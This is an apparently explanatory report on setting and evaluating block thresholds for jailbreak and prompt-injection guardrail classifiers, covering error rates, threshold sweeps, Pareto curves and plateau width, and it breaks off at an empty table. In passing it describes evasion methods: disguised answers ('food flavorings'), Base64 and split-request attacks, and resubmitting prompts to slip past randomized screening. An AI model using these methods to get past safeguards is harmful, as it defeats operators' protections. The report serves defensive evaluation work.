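# Threshold sweeps and plateau analysis for guardrail classifiers

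## What does a guardrail's block threshold decide?

A guardrail classifier is a program, usually a small machine-learning model, that screens the text going into or coming out of a large language model. Most of the literature concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. The classifier gives each input a risk score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. The system's operator chooses a block threshold, T, and the system blocks every input that scores at or above T. The threshold therefore determines how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests the system blocks.

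### Where the guardrail sits and where its score comes from

An input guard reads the prompt before the model does, so blocking there saves the cost of running the main model, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. An output guard reads the response, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Some systems combine the two. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail at Anthropic that scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the response as the model writes it, with the prompt in view. They built it because attackers had learned to make a model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless to a guard that could not see the question, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

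A guardrail can also work on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, calls guards pre-processing if they run before the model, intra-processing if they run inside it, and post-processing if they run after it.

The score can come from several sources. A dedicated classifier typically ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number per class, with the numbers adding up to 1. The risk score is the number for the attack class. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reads scores this way from three released detectors: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

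Other guardrails are language models that write out a verdict. *DecipherGuard* (2025) counts a prompt as unsafe when Meta's Llama Guard puts the word "unsafe" in the first line it generates. This gives a yes or a no, with no threshold to adjust. The probability of the verdict word can provide a score instead. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) asked two general-purpose models whether a text contained an injection and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first generated token (a word or a piece of one) as the score. Scores from verdict-writing models can change abruptly. When *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed prompts to such guardrails a tenth at a time, the score often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as one suspicious fragment appeared.

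A linear probe is simpler. It takes a vector of activations ψ from the model and computes

s = σ(w·ψ + b),

where training fixes the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained one on only 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts.

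Many of these scores look like probabilities, but Biswas's thresholds show why it is a mistake to treat them as such and block at 0.5. He set T for each detector at the 99th percentile of its scores on a collection of harmless prompts, so that 1% of those prompts would be blocked. The three thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, whose threshold was 0.004, a score of 0.01 is higher than at least 99% of the harmless prompts' scores, although as a probability it would mean that the prompt is almost certainly safe. Some scores do not lie between 0 and 1. *DecipherGuard* also tested a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, and its threshold for the same 1% rate was 106.

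### The two error rates

Every threshold produces two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

- The **benign block rate** B(T) is the share of harmless inputs with s ≥ T. Most papers call it the false-positive rate.
- The **attack success rate** A(T) is the share of attacks with s < T. Its complement, 1 − A(T), is the detection rate, which also goes by the names recall and true-positive rate.

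The pair (A(T), B(T)) is the operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term the same way, but with the detection rate in place of A. It also warns against confusing a well-placed operating point with probability calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of inputs that score 0.8 are attacks.

Raising the threshold can lower the benign block rate, but it can never lower the attack success rate. Suppose the operator raises the threshold from T to T′. Every input that scores at least T′ also scores at least T, so the system blocks nothing new. Inputs that score from T up to just below T′ were blocked before and now pass. Any harmless inputs among them lower the benign block rate, and any attacks among them raise the attack success rate. If no inputs fall in that range, neither rate changes. This argument holds for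 every classifier and every distribution of scores. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a vendor's guide to its own guardrail, lists as a common misconception the reverse belief that a lower threshold means fewer false alarms.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless inputs and attacks are normally distributed with means of 0 and 4, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1 each. The operator will accept a benign block rate of at most 1% and an attack success rate of at most 10%.

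| T | Benign block rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Only the middle row meets both limits. The system blocks too many harmless requests at 2.0 and lets too many attacks through at 3.0. Doing the same calculation at every threshold is called a threshold sweep.

All of this assumes that a high score means danger, but some papers use the opposite convention. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Attention Tracker, a detector whose "focus score" measures how much of the model's attention stays on the user's instruction. High focus suggests a harmless input, so the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold, and raising the threshold blocks more of them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reverses the scale by using one minus the focus score before it compares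 Attention Tracker with other detectors. Anyone who copies a threshold from one paper into another system should first check whether a high score means danger or safety in each.

### Why operators want so few false alarms

Even with a benign block rate of 1%, most blocked requests can be harmless if attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, a guardrail exactly at the example's two limits (90% detection and a 1% benign block rate) blocks 900 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. About 92% of the 10,890 blocked requests are therefore harmless.

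The general formula for this share, known as precision, is

precision = D·p / (D·p + B·(1 − p)),

where D is the detection rate, B the benign block rate and p the share of attacks in the traffic. When p is small, better detection hardly helps. A guardrail that caught all 1,000 attacks and kept its 1% benign block rate would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the benign block rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise precision to 47%.

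Measured detectors behave as the formula predicts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two neural detectors that do very well on ordinary test data. Their precision was 0.893 and 0.813 when one input in ten was an attack, but the same operating points imply precision of 0.070 and 0.038 when one in a thousand is. 0DIN reports that its product detects 88% of attacks and blocks 9% of benign prompts at the default threshold of 0.5. It calculates that if 1% of prompts are attacks, about one flagged prompt in eleven is a real one. The true share of attacks in a product's traffic usually has to be guessed, so these precisions are useful for their order of magnitude, not as forecasts for a particular deployment.

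This is why operators who block automatically aim well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the first guardrails they compared refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, the forerunner of Prompt Guard 2, at its default threshold and found that it blocked 2.9% of benign inputs and detected 22.8% of attacks. The paper doubts that any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use.

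False alarms are even more disruptive for agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, because one task can involve several tool outputs and a single false alarm may stop it. In Liu's replay of harmless tasks from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the confirmation message "Password updated." a score of 1.00.

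### Attacks that pass and attacks that work

"Attack success rate" has two meanings in the literature, which can give very different numbers for the same guardrail. Shire and Kim count an attack as a success if the input evades the detector, and they don't study what the model then does with it. Other work counts an attack as a success only if the model goes on to do harm. Cunningham and colleagues graded the answers that human testers extracted, and recorded a high-risk vulnerability only when an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

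Biswas measured both quantities on the same set of attacks. Of 210 injections hidden in documents, 143 passed ProtectAI v2, an attack success rate of 68% in the first sense. He then fed all 210 to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no other defence. Only 41% worked, and 26% both passed the detector and worked, which is the attack success rate in the second sense. The injections that the detector missed worked 38% of the time and those it caught worked 46% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The gap between the two rates therefore does not mean that the detector missed only ineffective injections. A different target model would change the second rate but not the first.

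*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities, and this ambiguity makes that mistake easy. T determines only what passes, so from here on, attack success rate has the first meaning, the share of attacks that score below T.

### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on guardrails often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every harmless input gets 1. In the numerical example, the AUROC is about 0.998 for all three rows of the table, including the two that break a limit.

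AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example preserves the order, so the AUROC is still 0.998. But attack scores now centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a threshold left at 2.5 lets 84% of them pass. Biswas found a similar failure in practice. He used a language model as a judge, set its threshold on plain prompts and then tested it on attacks that hide instructions in documents to hijack a model's output. The AUROC was a respectable 0.909, but the judge missed 80.5% of the attacks. He attributes the failure entirely to the threshold, because the scores had shrunk towards the bottom of the scale. That is plausible, since the judge was blocking only 0.1% of harmless documents against a target of 1%, which left room to lower T. But an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't show how many more attacks a lower threshold would have caught without blocking too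 many harmless documents.

AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all benign block rates from 0% to 100%. A deployed guardrail has to work at benign block rates below 1%, which make up only a hundredth of that average. A classifier could catch no attacks in that range and still reach an AUROC of 0.99. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a milder case from real data, in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but 0.4% of its alerts would be correct if one case in a thousand were an attack. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a stated low benign block rate, separately for each type of attack, and keeping AUROC as a supplementary measure of ranking.

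### Different guardrails, different balances

Released guardrails come with their own thresholds or verdicts, which differ widely in how they balance missed attacks against false alarms. Shire and Kim ran four released guardrails on a test set containing 2,070 injections and, separately, on 1,472 hard-benign prompts, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks because they discuss security or contain instruction-like wording. They also tried a second threshold for two of the four guardrails.

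| Guardrail and threshold | Attacks detected | Hard-benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI, 0.5 (default) | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| DeBERTa-PI, 0.986 | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| ProtectAI v2, 0.5 (default) | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, 0.002 | 91.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B (default) | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (default) | 36.9% | 15.2% |

Both guardrails with two rows block fewer prompts and detect fewer attacks at the higher threshold, as they must. At their default thresholds, neither ProtectAI v2 nor Prompt Guard 2 is better on both measures, because ProtectAI v2 catches more than twice as many attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Artificial Analysis calls the two ends of this range restrictive and permissive, and ties the choice between them to how much each error harms the product. Even at a threshold of 0.986, DeBERTa-PI catches fewer attacks than ProtectAI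 v2 does at 0.002 and blocks more than twice as many harmless prompts, so its poor results on these tests come from how it ranks inputs as well as from where its threshold is set.

The two columns come from different test sets. Shire and Kim chose the hard-benign prompts to provoke false alarms, so for some of these guardrails the right-hand figures are far higher than ordinary traffic would produce. On Liu's 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 2 blocked 0.6% at its default threshold. ProtectAI v2 blocked 30.1%, a larger share than it blocked of the hard-benign prompts.

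## How is a threshold sweep run, and what does its Pareto curve show?

A threshold sweep computes the benign block rate and the attack success rate at every threshold that would change which inputs are blocked. It needs a set of inputs labelled as harmless or as attacks. The classifier scores each input only once, because changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. Sorting the scores and counting the blocked inputs of each kind then gives both rates at each threshold.

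### Sorting and counting

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a one-pass procedure that works for any classifier with a numerical output. For a guardrail, it has four steps:

1. Score every labelled input and store the raw score with its label.
2. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, keeping a running count of the attacks and another of the harmless inputs.
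4. After the last input with a given score, record the operating point for T equal to that score. The benign block rate is the harmless count divided by the total number of harmless inputs. The attack success rate is one minus the attack count divided by the total number of attacks.

Suppose a test set has four attacks, with scores of 0.97, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.04, and four harmless inputs, with scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. The sweep gives seven operating points:

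| T | Attacks blocked | Harmless inputs blocked | Attack success rate | Benign block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 3 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

A threshold between two of these scores blocks the same inputs as the higher score, so a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as 0.80. The seven rows therefore cover every threshold except those above 0.97, which block nothing.

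Step 4 records a point only after the last input with a given score, because scores can tie. One attack and one harmless input both score 0.80. If the procedure recorded a point between them, the result would depend on which came first in the list, and no threshold could reproduce it. Rounding creates such ties, which is a reason to store raw scores. In Liu's replay of agent tasks, PIGuard gave a harmless confirmation message a score of 1.00. If the stored scores have only two decimals, no threshold can separate that message from an attack that scored 0.9999. The safest number to store is the logit, the input to the softmax or σ, because in single-precision arithmetic σ turns every logit above about 17 into exactly 1.

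Trying a grid of round thresholds, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, instead of sorting the scores can miss useful settings. In the small example, the grid misses 0.04, the highest threshold that stops all four attacks. Real guardrails can also need thresholds below the grid. Biswas set thresholds below 0.03 for three released detectors. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a small local guardrail with a default threshold of 0.25. At that setting it caught every attack of two kinds, harmful requests encoded in Base64 and requests followed by machine-generated gibberish. For a third kind, DrAttack, which splits a harmful request and hides the pieces in a harmless template, they had to lower the threshold to 0.03. The grid can also end too low, since DeBERTa-PI still blocked most of Shire and Kim's hard-benign prompts at a threshold of 0.986.

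Using the observed scores as thresholds avoids the problem with no extra work. If a plot has room for only a few thresholds, percentiles of the scores for harmless inputs work better than round numbers, because they place the thresholds where the benign block rate changes.

### Reading the curve

In the running example, with harmless scores centred on 0 and attack scores on 4, both error rates follow from Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

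B(T) = 1 − Φ(T) and A(T) = Φ(T − 4).

| T | Benign block rate | Attack success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.68% | 0.62% | 0.14 |
| 2.0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 1.0 |
| 2.33 | 0.99% | 4.7% | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 6.7% | 7.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 55 |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 30.9% | 403 |

Only the rows for thresholds 2.33 and 2.5 meet both limits (1% for benign blocking and 10% for attack success). Every threshold between them also meets both limits, so the two belong to one plateau.

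The curve of attack success rate against benign block rate slopes downward, and the best performance is at the lower left. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same points flipped vertically because its vertical axis is the detection rate, so the best performance is at the upper left.

The last column of the table gives the steepness of either curve at T. For small changes in T, this is how many percentage points the attack success rate rises for each percentage point cut from the benign block rate. It equals the density of attack scores at T divided by the density of harmless scores at T, because raising the threshold slightly lets through the inputs that score just above T. In the running example, the ratio is e^(4T − 8). Cutting the benign block rate by 0.01 points raises the attack success rate by about 0.07 points at T = 2.5 and about 0.6 points at T = 3.0.

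The slope also shows what a choice of threshold implies about costs. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per input as

p·A·c_miss + (1 − p)·B·c_block,

where p is the share of attacks in the traffic, c_miss is the cost of a missed attack and c_block is the cost of blocking a harmless request. (They use the detection rate, 1 − A, where this formula has A.) The cost is lowest where the slope equals (1 − p)·c_block / (p·c_miss). If one input in a thousand is an attack, an operator who chooses T = 2.5 is behaving as if a missed attack were about 135 times as costly as a blocked harmless request, since 999/135 is 7.4. Choosing T = 3.0 implies a ratio of about 18, and T = 2.0 a ratio of 999. An operator who can't put a price on either error can still check whether the implied ratio seems reasonable.

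The part of the curve that matters for a guardrail is almost invisible on a linear plot, because benign block rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal distances, so rates below 1% fill half of an axis running from 0.01% to 100%. The same problem arises in research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) criticises earlier work for reporting results at false-positive rates between 3% and 40%, which are too high to be useful in practice. One attack it examines has a true-positive rate of 0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing. The paper recommends plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and optionally also reporting the true-positive rate at one fixed low false-positive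 rate. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) still gives the same advice.

Logarithmic axes cannot show a measured rate of zero, so a plot has to mark those thresholds separately. They also turn the slope into a ratio of relative changes. In the running example, a curve with both axes logarithmic is flatter at T = 3.0 than at T = 2.5, although the same small cut in the benign block rate raises attack success by over seven times as many percentage points at T = 3.0. Logarithmic axes are good for finding an operating point in the low range, but the trade-off between the two rates should be calculated from the percentages themselves.

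### Why the curve doesn't pick a threshold

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on one. A point that no other point dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto-optimal points form the Pareto curve.

In the running example, every threshold is Pareto-optimal, because raising T always lowers the benign block rate and always raises the attack success rate. Even absurd settings such as T = −3, which blocks 99.9% of harmless inputs, are on the curve. An operator therefore needs another criterion to choose a threshold, such as limits on the error rates or an estimate of how many times worse a successful attack is than a blocked harmless input.

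A sweep of a finite test set contains some dominated thresholds. In the eight-input example, 0.35 dominates 0.80, because lowering T from 0.80 to 0.35 catches another attack and happens to block no more harmless inputs. This happens more often when the test set is smaller.

Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, ran a sweep in which such gaps affect the result. The setting is a programming tutor that should give hints and withhold complete solutions, so the attackers are students trying to extract the answer. The test set has 369 attacks from six attack families and 111 harmless questions, in English and Portuguese. All of them are synthetic, written with the help of a language model and reviewed by hand. Maiorano ran the larger Prompt Guard 2 once, stored its scores and computed both error rates at 11 thresholds:

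| T | Attack success rate | Benign block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.0% | 3.60% |
| 0.031 (default) | 38.5% | 3.60% |
| 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 53.9% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 56.1% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 58.8% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 58.8% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 60.7% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 62.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 65.3% | 0% |

The benign block rate changes only once, between thresholds of 0.031 and 0.05, when four harmless questions stop being blocked and eight more attacks pass. A grid from 0.1 to 0.9 would have shown a benign block rate of zero throughout. Raising the threshold above 0.05 lets another 91 attacks through without unblocking any more harmless questions in this test set.

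Only two of the 11 thresholds are Pareto-optimal: 0.01, which dominates the default, and 0.05, which dominates every higher threshold. But 111 harmless questions are too few to establish that 0.05 and 0.5 have the same benign block rate. Maiorano calculates that a system that blocked none of the 111 could still have a true rate of up to 2.67% (a one-sided 95% bound). On a larger set, 0.05 might block 1% of harmless questions and 0.5 almost none, in which case neither would dominate the other.

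Dominance is more informative when comparing different guardrails. Maiorano also built a pipeline of regular expressions and structural checks, which lets 46.3% of the attacks pass and blocks no harmless questions. At a threshold of 0.05, Prompt Guard also blocks no harmless questions and lets fewer attacks through, so it dominates the pipeline on these two error rates. Maiorano's claim that Prompt Guard can't match the pipeline at any threshold while staying fast therefore depends on speed. The pipeline takes 2.5 milliseconds per query, compared with 74 for Prompt Guard.

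NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that used GPT-4.1 to judge each query, made far fewer errors. In its permissive setting, it let 2.4% of attacks pass and blocked no harmless questions, so it dominates every row of the table on both error rates, but it took about 1.7 seconds per query. When delay is a third criterion, none of the three guardrails dominates another. An operator has to decide how much delay to accept for a lower attack success rate. Cost matters too, because NeMo needs paid calls to a language model.

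### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

Maiorano's default threshold of 0.031 was chosen on a separate calibration set to block at most 1% of harmless questions, but it blocked 3.6% of those in the test set. The calibration set was a 20% split, which implies about 120 queries, around 28 of them harmless. With so few, blocking at most 1% means blocking none, so the threshold had to lie above all 28 harmless scores. If it was just above the highest of them, a new harmless question from the same source would have a 1 in 29 chance (3.4%) of scoring higher, which is close to the 3.6% observed on the test set.

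The calibration error is visible only because Maiorano measured the benign block rate on questions not used to set the threshold. A threshold chosen to fit one set of inputs also fits that set's chance features, so error rates measured on the same set tend to be too low. Choosing 0.05 from the table because of its 0% rate would create the same problem by turning the test set into a calibration set. A fair estimate would then need a third set.

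*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Its detector averages the outputs of three small neural networks. On 50 synthetic prompts, moving T from 0.5 to 0.65 raised the detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, from 0.77 to 0.92. But they found the 0.92 by sweeping the threshold over those same 50 prompts. On 200 new prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public collection that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, the best F1 was 0.71.

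Even the F1 score of 0.71 is optimistic, because its threshold, T = 0.80, was chosen by a fresh sweep on the same 200 prompts. At that threshold, the detector blocked 53% of the harmless requests. The threshold of 0.65 that Neves and colleagues had chosen earlier is lower, so it must block at least as many. They warn in the same paper that tuning a threshold on the final test set makes the results too optimistic. Their two sets also differ in content, so not all of the drop in F1 comes from tuning.

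The one good reason to tune a threshold on the test set is to find the limit of what any threshold can achieve. Shire and Kim did this for a detector they had trained from the language model DeBERTa-v3. They looked for a threshold that would block at most 5% of their hard-benign prompts, using the labels of those same prompts. No operator could do this in practice, and it favours the detector. Among thresholds that still caught at least half of the attacks, the lowest share of hard-benign prompts blocked was 15.5%. Even the best choice of T gives about three times the target rate, so this detector would need better scores to meet the target on those prompts.

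### The convex hull and random mixing

Pareto dominance removes few candidates in a comparison of several guardrails. Shire and Kim tested four released guardrails at six operating points in total. Pareto dominance removes only one of the six, DeBERTa-PI at 0.986, which is dominated by ProtectAI v2 at 0.002.

Provost and Fawcett use a stricter test, the ROC convex hull. The ROC plot shows each operating point, plus the lower left corner (block nothing) and the upper right corner (block everything). The hull is the path of a string stretched tightly over the upper left side of these points, from one corner to the other. Operating points with equal expected cost lie on straight lines, whose slope depends on the costs of errors and the share of attacks. The best point touches the highest such line, and a point below the hull never does, so a guardrail below the hull never has the lowest expected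 cost, whatever the error costs and share of attacks.

Of the five Pareto-optimal points in Shire and Kim's test, only the two from ProtectAI v2 are on the convex hull. Prompt Guard 2 detected 36.9% of attacks and blocked 15.2% of hard-benign prompts. ProtectAI v2 at its default threshold detected 85.8% and blocked 21.6%. An operator who sent a random 70% of inputs through ProtectAI v2 and let the other 30% pass unscreened would detect 60.1% of attacks and block 15.1% of hard-benign prompts, better than Prompt Guard 2 on both measures.

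The same construction works for any two operating points. For each input, the system flips a weighted coin to choose which threshold to apply, and its average error rates lie on the straight line between the two points. Provost and Fawcett prove that this reaches every point on the hull. Choosing at random can help when many inputs share a score and the sweep jumps from too many false alarms to too few detections.

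Where the curve bows toward the origin, choosing at random between two thresholds gives a worse tradeoff than using a single threshold between them. In the running example, choosing between T = 2.0 and T = 3.0 with equal probability gives a benign block rate of 1.2% and an attack success rate of 9.1%. A single threshold of about 2.26 has the same benign block rate but an attack success rate of only about 4%.

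Mixing has another weakness in security, because the proof counts each input once but attackers can try again. In the mixture with 30% unscreened inputs, an attacker who submits the same prompt five times has an 83% chance that at least one copy goes unscreened. The system could base the coin flip on the prompt's text so that exact copies are always treated the same way, but a small change of wording would trigger a new flip. For a guardrail, the hull is therefore more useful for ruling out candidates than for deciding how to deploy them.

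Which classifiers lie on the hull also depends on the harmless inputs used. On Liu's tool outputs from AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 2 blocked 0.6% and ProtectAI v2 blocked 30.1%. If these rates replace the ones for hard-benign prompts and the detection rates stay the same, Prompt Guard 2 moves onto the hull.

### Searching over prompts and filters together

A sweep can vary the system prompt as well as the threshold. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched over combinations of system prompts and output filters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The system prompt could include any combination of four safety instructions, two against jailbreaks and two against malware requests. The filter was a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model, and it scored the prompt and response together. It was either off or set to replace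 the response with a refusal at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. Abdulkadir tested each of the 16 × 3 = 48 configurations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

The same classifier then judged the final responses, so the results below are the shares of responses it rated harmful, not the rates at which attacks passed the filter. The last column is not a benign block rate either, since it is 42% even with no filter.

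| Safety instructions | Filter threshold | Malware requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No filter | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| None | 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| None | 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| Two against jailbreaks | 0.5 | 38% | 90% | 30% |
| Two against jailbreaks, one against malware | 0.5 | 42% | 90% | 16% |
| All four | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% |

Dominance is informative here because these configurations don't lie along a single score. Each of the first three rows is worse than one of the last three on at least one measure and better on none. None of the last three dominates another, so choosing among them requires weighting the measures. Abdulkadir gives a weight of 0.4 to each of the two attack measures and 0.1 each to harmless prompts and delay. Leaving out delay, the last three rows score 0.542, 0.544 and 0.542, where lower is better. Changing the verdict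 on one harmless prompt moves the score by 0.002, which is the entire gap. Doubling the weight on harmless prompts would put the fifth row clearly ahead. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the weights are hand-picked and suggests treating the measures as separate objectives in a real deployment.

The two filter thresholds show why a sweep should use stored scores. Abdulkadir calls 0.8 the strict setting and 0.5 the mild one, although a filter at 0.5 replaces every response that a filter at 0.8 would, and more. On a fixed set of responses, the 0.5 filter should therefore leave no more harmful responses than the 0.8 filter. Without safety instructions, however, 44% of the malware responses counted as harmful at 0.5 and 38% at 0.8. This is probably because the model wrote new responses for each configuration, with some randomness, so the comparison mixes the effect of the threshold with chance. A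 better design would generate responses once for each of the 16 system prompts, store the classifier's scores and sweep the filter's threshold over them. That would require a third as many responses and cover every threshold instead of two.

The jailbreak column also raises doubt about the judge. The filter at 0.5 replaces every response that scores 0.5 or more, yet the classifier still rated 90% of the final responses harmful. If the classifier used the same cutoff when judging, those responses must be refusals that it flagged because of the jailbreak prompt beside them.

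System prompts do require new responses for every combination, so an exhaustive grid is slow. The 48 configurations needed 7,200 responses at about eight seconds each, which took some 16 hours. Abdulkadir therefore also tried Optuna, a software library that uses the results so far to choose the next configuration to test. It ran 24 trials with 10 prompts from each set, and Abdulkadir then retested the best five configurations on all 150 prompts. The best of these were about as good as the best of the grid, and the search took roughly an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir reports an order-of-magnitude saving in evaluations. That is right for the trials alone, which used 720 responses, but the retests bring the total to 1,470, about a fifth of the grid's. With 10 prompts per set, a single verdict moves a rate by 10 percentage points, so the short trials are enough to eliminate poor configurations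 but not to rank good ones that differ by a few points.

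## What is a plateau, and how wide must it be?

A plateau is an unbroken range of thresholds at which a guardrail keeps both the benign block rate and the attack success rate within their limits. Its width matters because scores can change after the operator sets the threshold. Users phrase harmless requests in new ways, attackers change their methods, and developers update the model whose activations a probe reads.

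### Plateaus and flat stretches

A plateau depends on how high the error rates are, not on how fast they change. On a plot, it is easy to mistake a flat stretch for one, which is a range of thresholds over which an error rate hardly changes. In the running example, the plateau for limits of 1% and 10% runs from 2.33 to 2.72, but over that range the benign block rate falls from 1% to 0.33% and the attack success rate rises from 4.7% to 10%. In Maiorano's sweep of Prompt Guard 2, neither rate changed between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.85, but 58.8% of the attacks passed, so no threshold in that range would meet a 10% limit.

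A flat summary score can hide a large change in one of the error rates. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a detector for models that accept images as well as text. A linear probe at each layer of the model estimates how unsafe the input looks. A second small network is trained on harmless inputs alone to reproduce this series of estimates, and the size of its error is the risk score. They varied the threshold T from the 10th to the 99th percentile of the scores on about 200 harmless inputs. The F1 score changed less for their detector than for the five others they tested, and they conclude that it works well whichever percentile the operator picks.

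Their figures for one model, LLaVA, show why F1 is a poor guide here. The lowest attack score in the tests was 0.078, so the attack success rate is zero at every threshold up to that point. Over the same range, the benign block rate falls from 100% at T = 0 to 2.5% at 0.075, the threshold they chose. (The 2.5% follows from their F1 score of 0.988, which means ten false alarms given 400 attacks, 400 harmless inputs and no missed attacks.) False alarms have little effect on F1 on such a balanced test set. If the detector misses nothing, cutting the benign block rate from 10% to 1% raises F1 only from 0.95 to 0.995.

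The detector has a plateau for limits of 1% and 10% on this test set, but the plateau begins above the chosen threshold. With T set to block 1% of the harmless inputs, the detector still caught at least 99.8% of each kind of attack.

A Geiger counter's count rate hardly changes over a range of tube voltages. Physicists call this range a plateau, though in this report's terms it is a flat stretch. Operators commonly run the tube near the middle of the range so that small changes in voltage have little effect on the count rate. Instructions from the University of Toronto put the best operating point lower, about a third of the way up the range.

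### Finding the two edges

The lower edge of the plateau, L, is the lowest threshold that meets the benign limit. The upper edge, U, is the highest threshold that meets the attack limit. The width is

W = U − L.

Raising the threshold can't raise the benign block rate or lower the attack success rate. So every threshold above L also meets the benign limit, and every threshold below U also meets the attack limit. The thresholds that meet both limits are exactly those from L to U, which means a guardrail can't have two separate plateaus for the same limits and test set. If U is below L, no threshold meets both limits.

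Both edges come from the sorted scores of a threshold sweep. If the limits allow the guardrail to block k harmless inputs, L lies just above the harmless score ranked k + 1 from the top. If they allow m attacks to pass, U is the attack score ranked m + 1 from the bottom. In the eight-input example from the previous section, with limits of 25% on both rates, k and m are both 1. The second-highest harmless score is 0.10 and the second-lowest attack score is 0.35, so the plateau runs from just above 0.10 up to 0.35. With limits of 1% and 10%, k and m are both 0. L is then just above 0.80 and U is 0.04, so no threshold meets both limits.

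When the limits allow no errors, a single input sets each edge of the plateau. In Liang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, the highest score among the main set of harmless inputs was 0.238. The lowest score for one attack, MML, was 0.443, which leaves a plateau 0.20 wide. The lowest score for another attack, JOOD, was 0.078, so no threshold separates it perfectly from the harmless inputs, even though the AUROC is 0.9997. A guardrail that has to stop both attacks with one threshold has no error-free threshold either, because the lower of the two upper edges limits it.

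For normally distributed scores, the edges follow from the means and standard deviations. In the running example, 1% of harmless scores lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above their mean of 0, so L = 2.33. Since 10% of attack scores lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below their mean of 4, U = 2.72 and W = 0.39. In the next table, the mean attack score and the limits change one at a time.

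| Mean attack score | Benign limit | Attack limit | L | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
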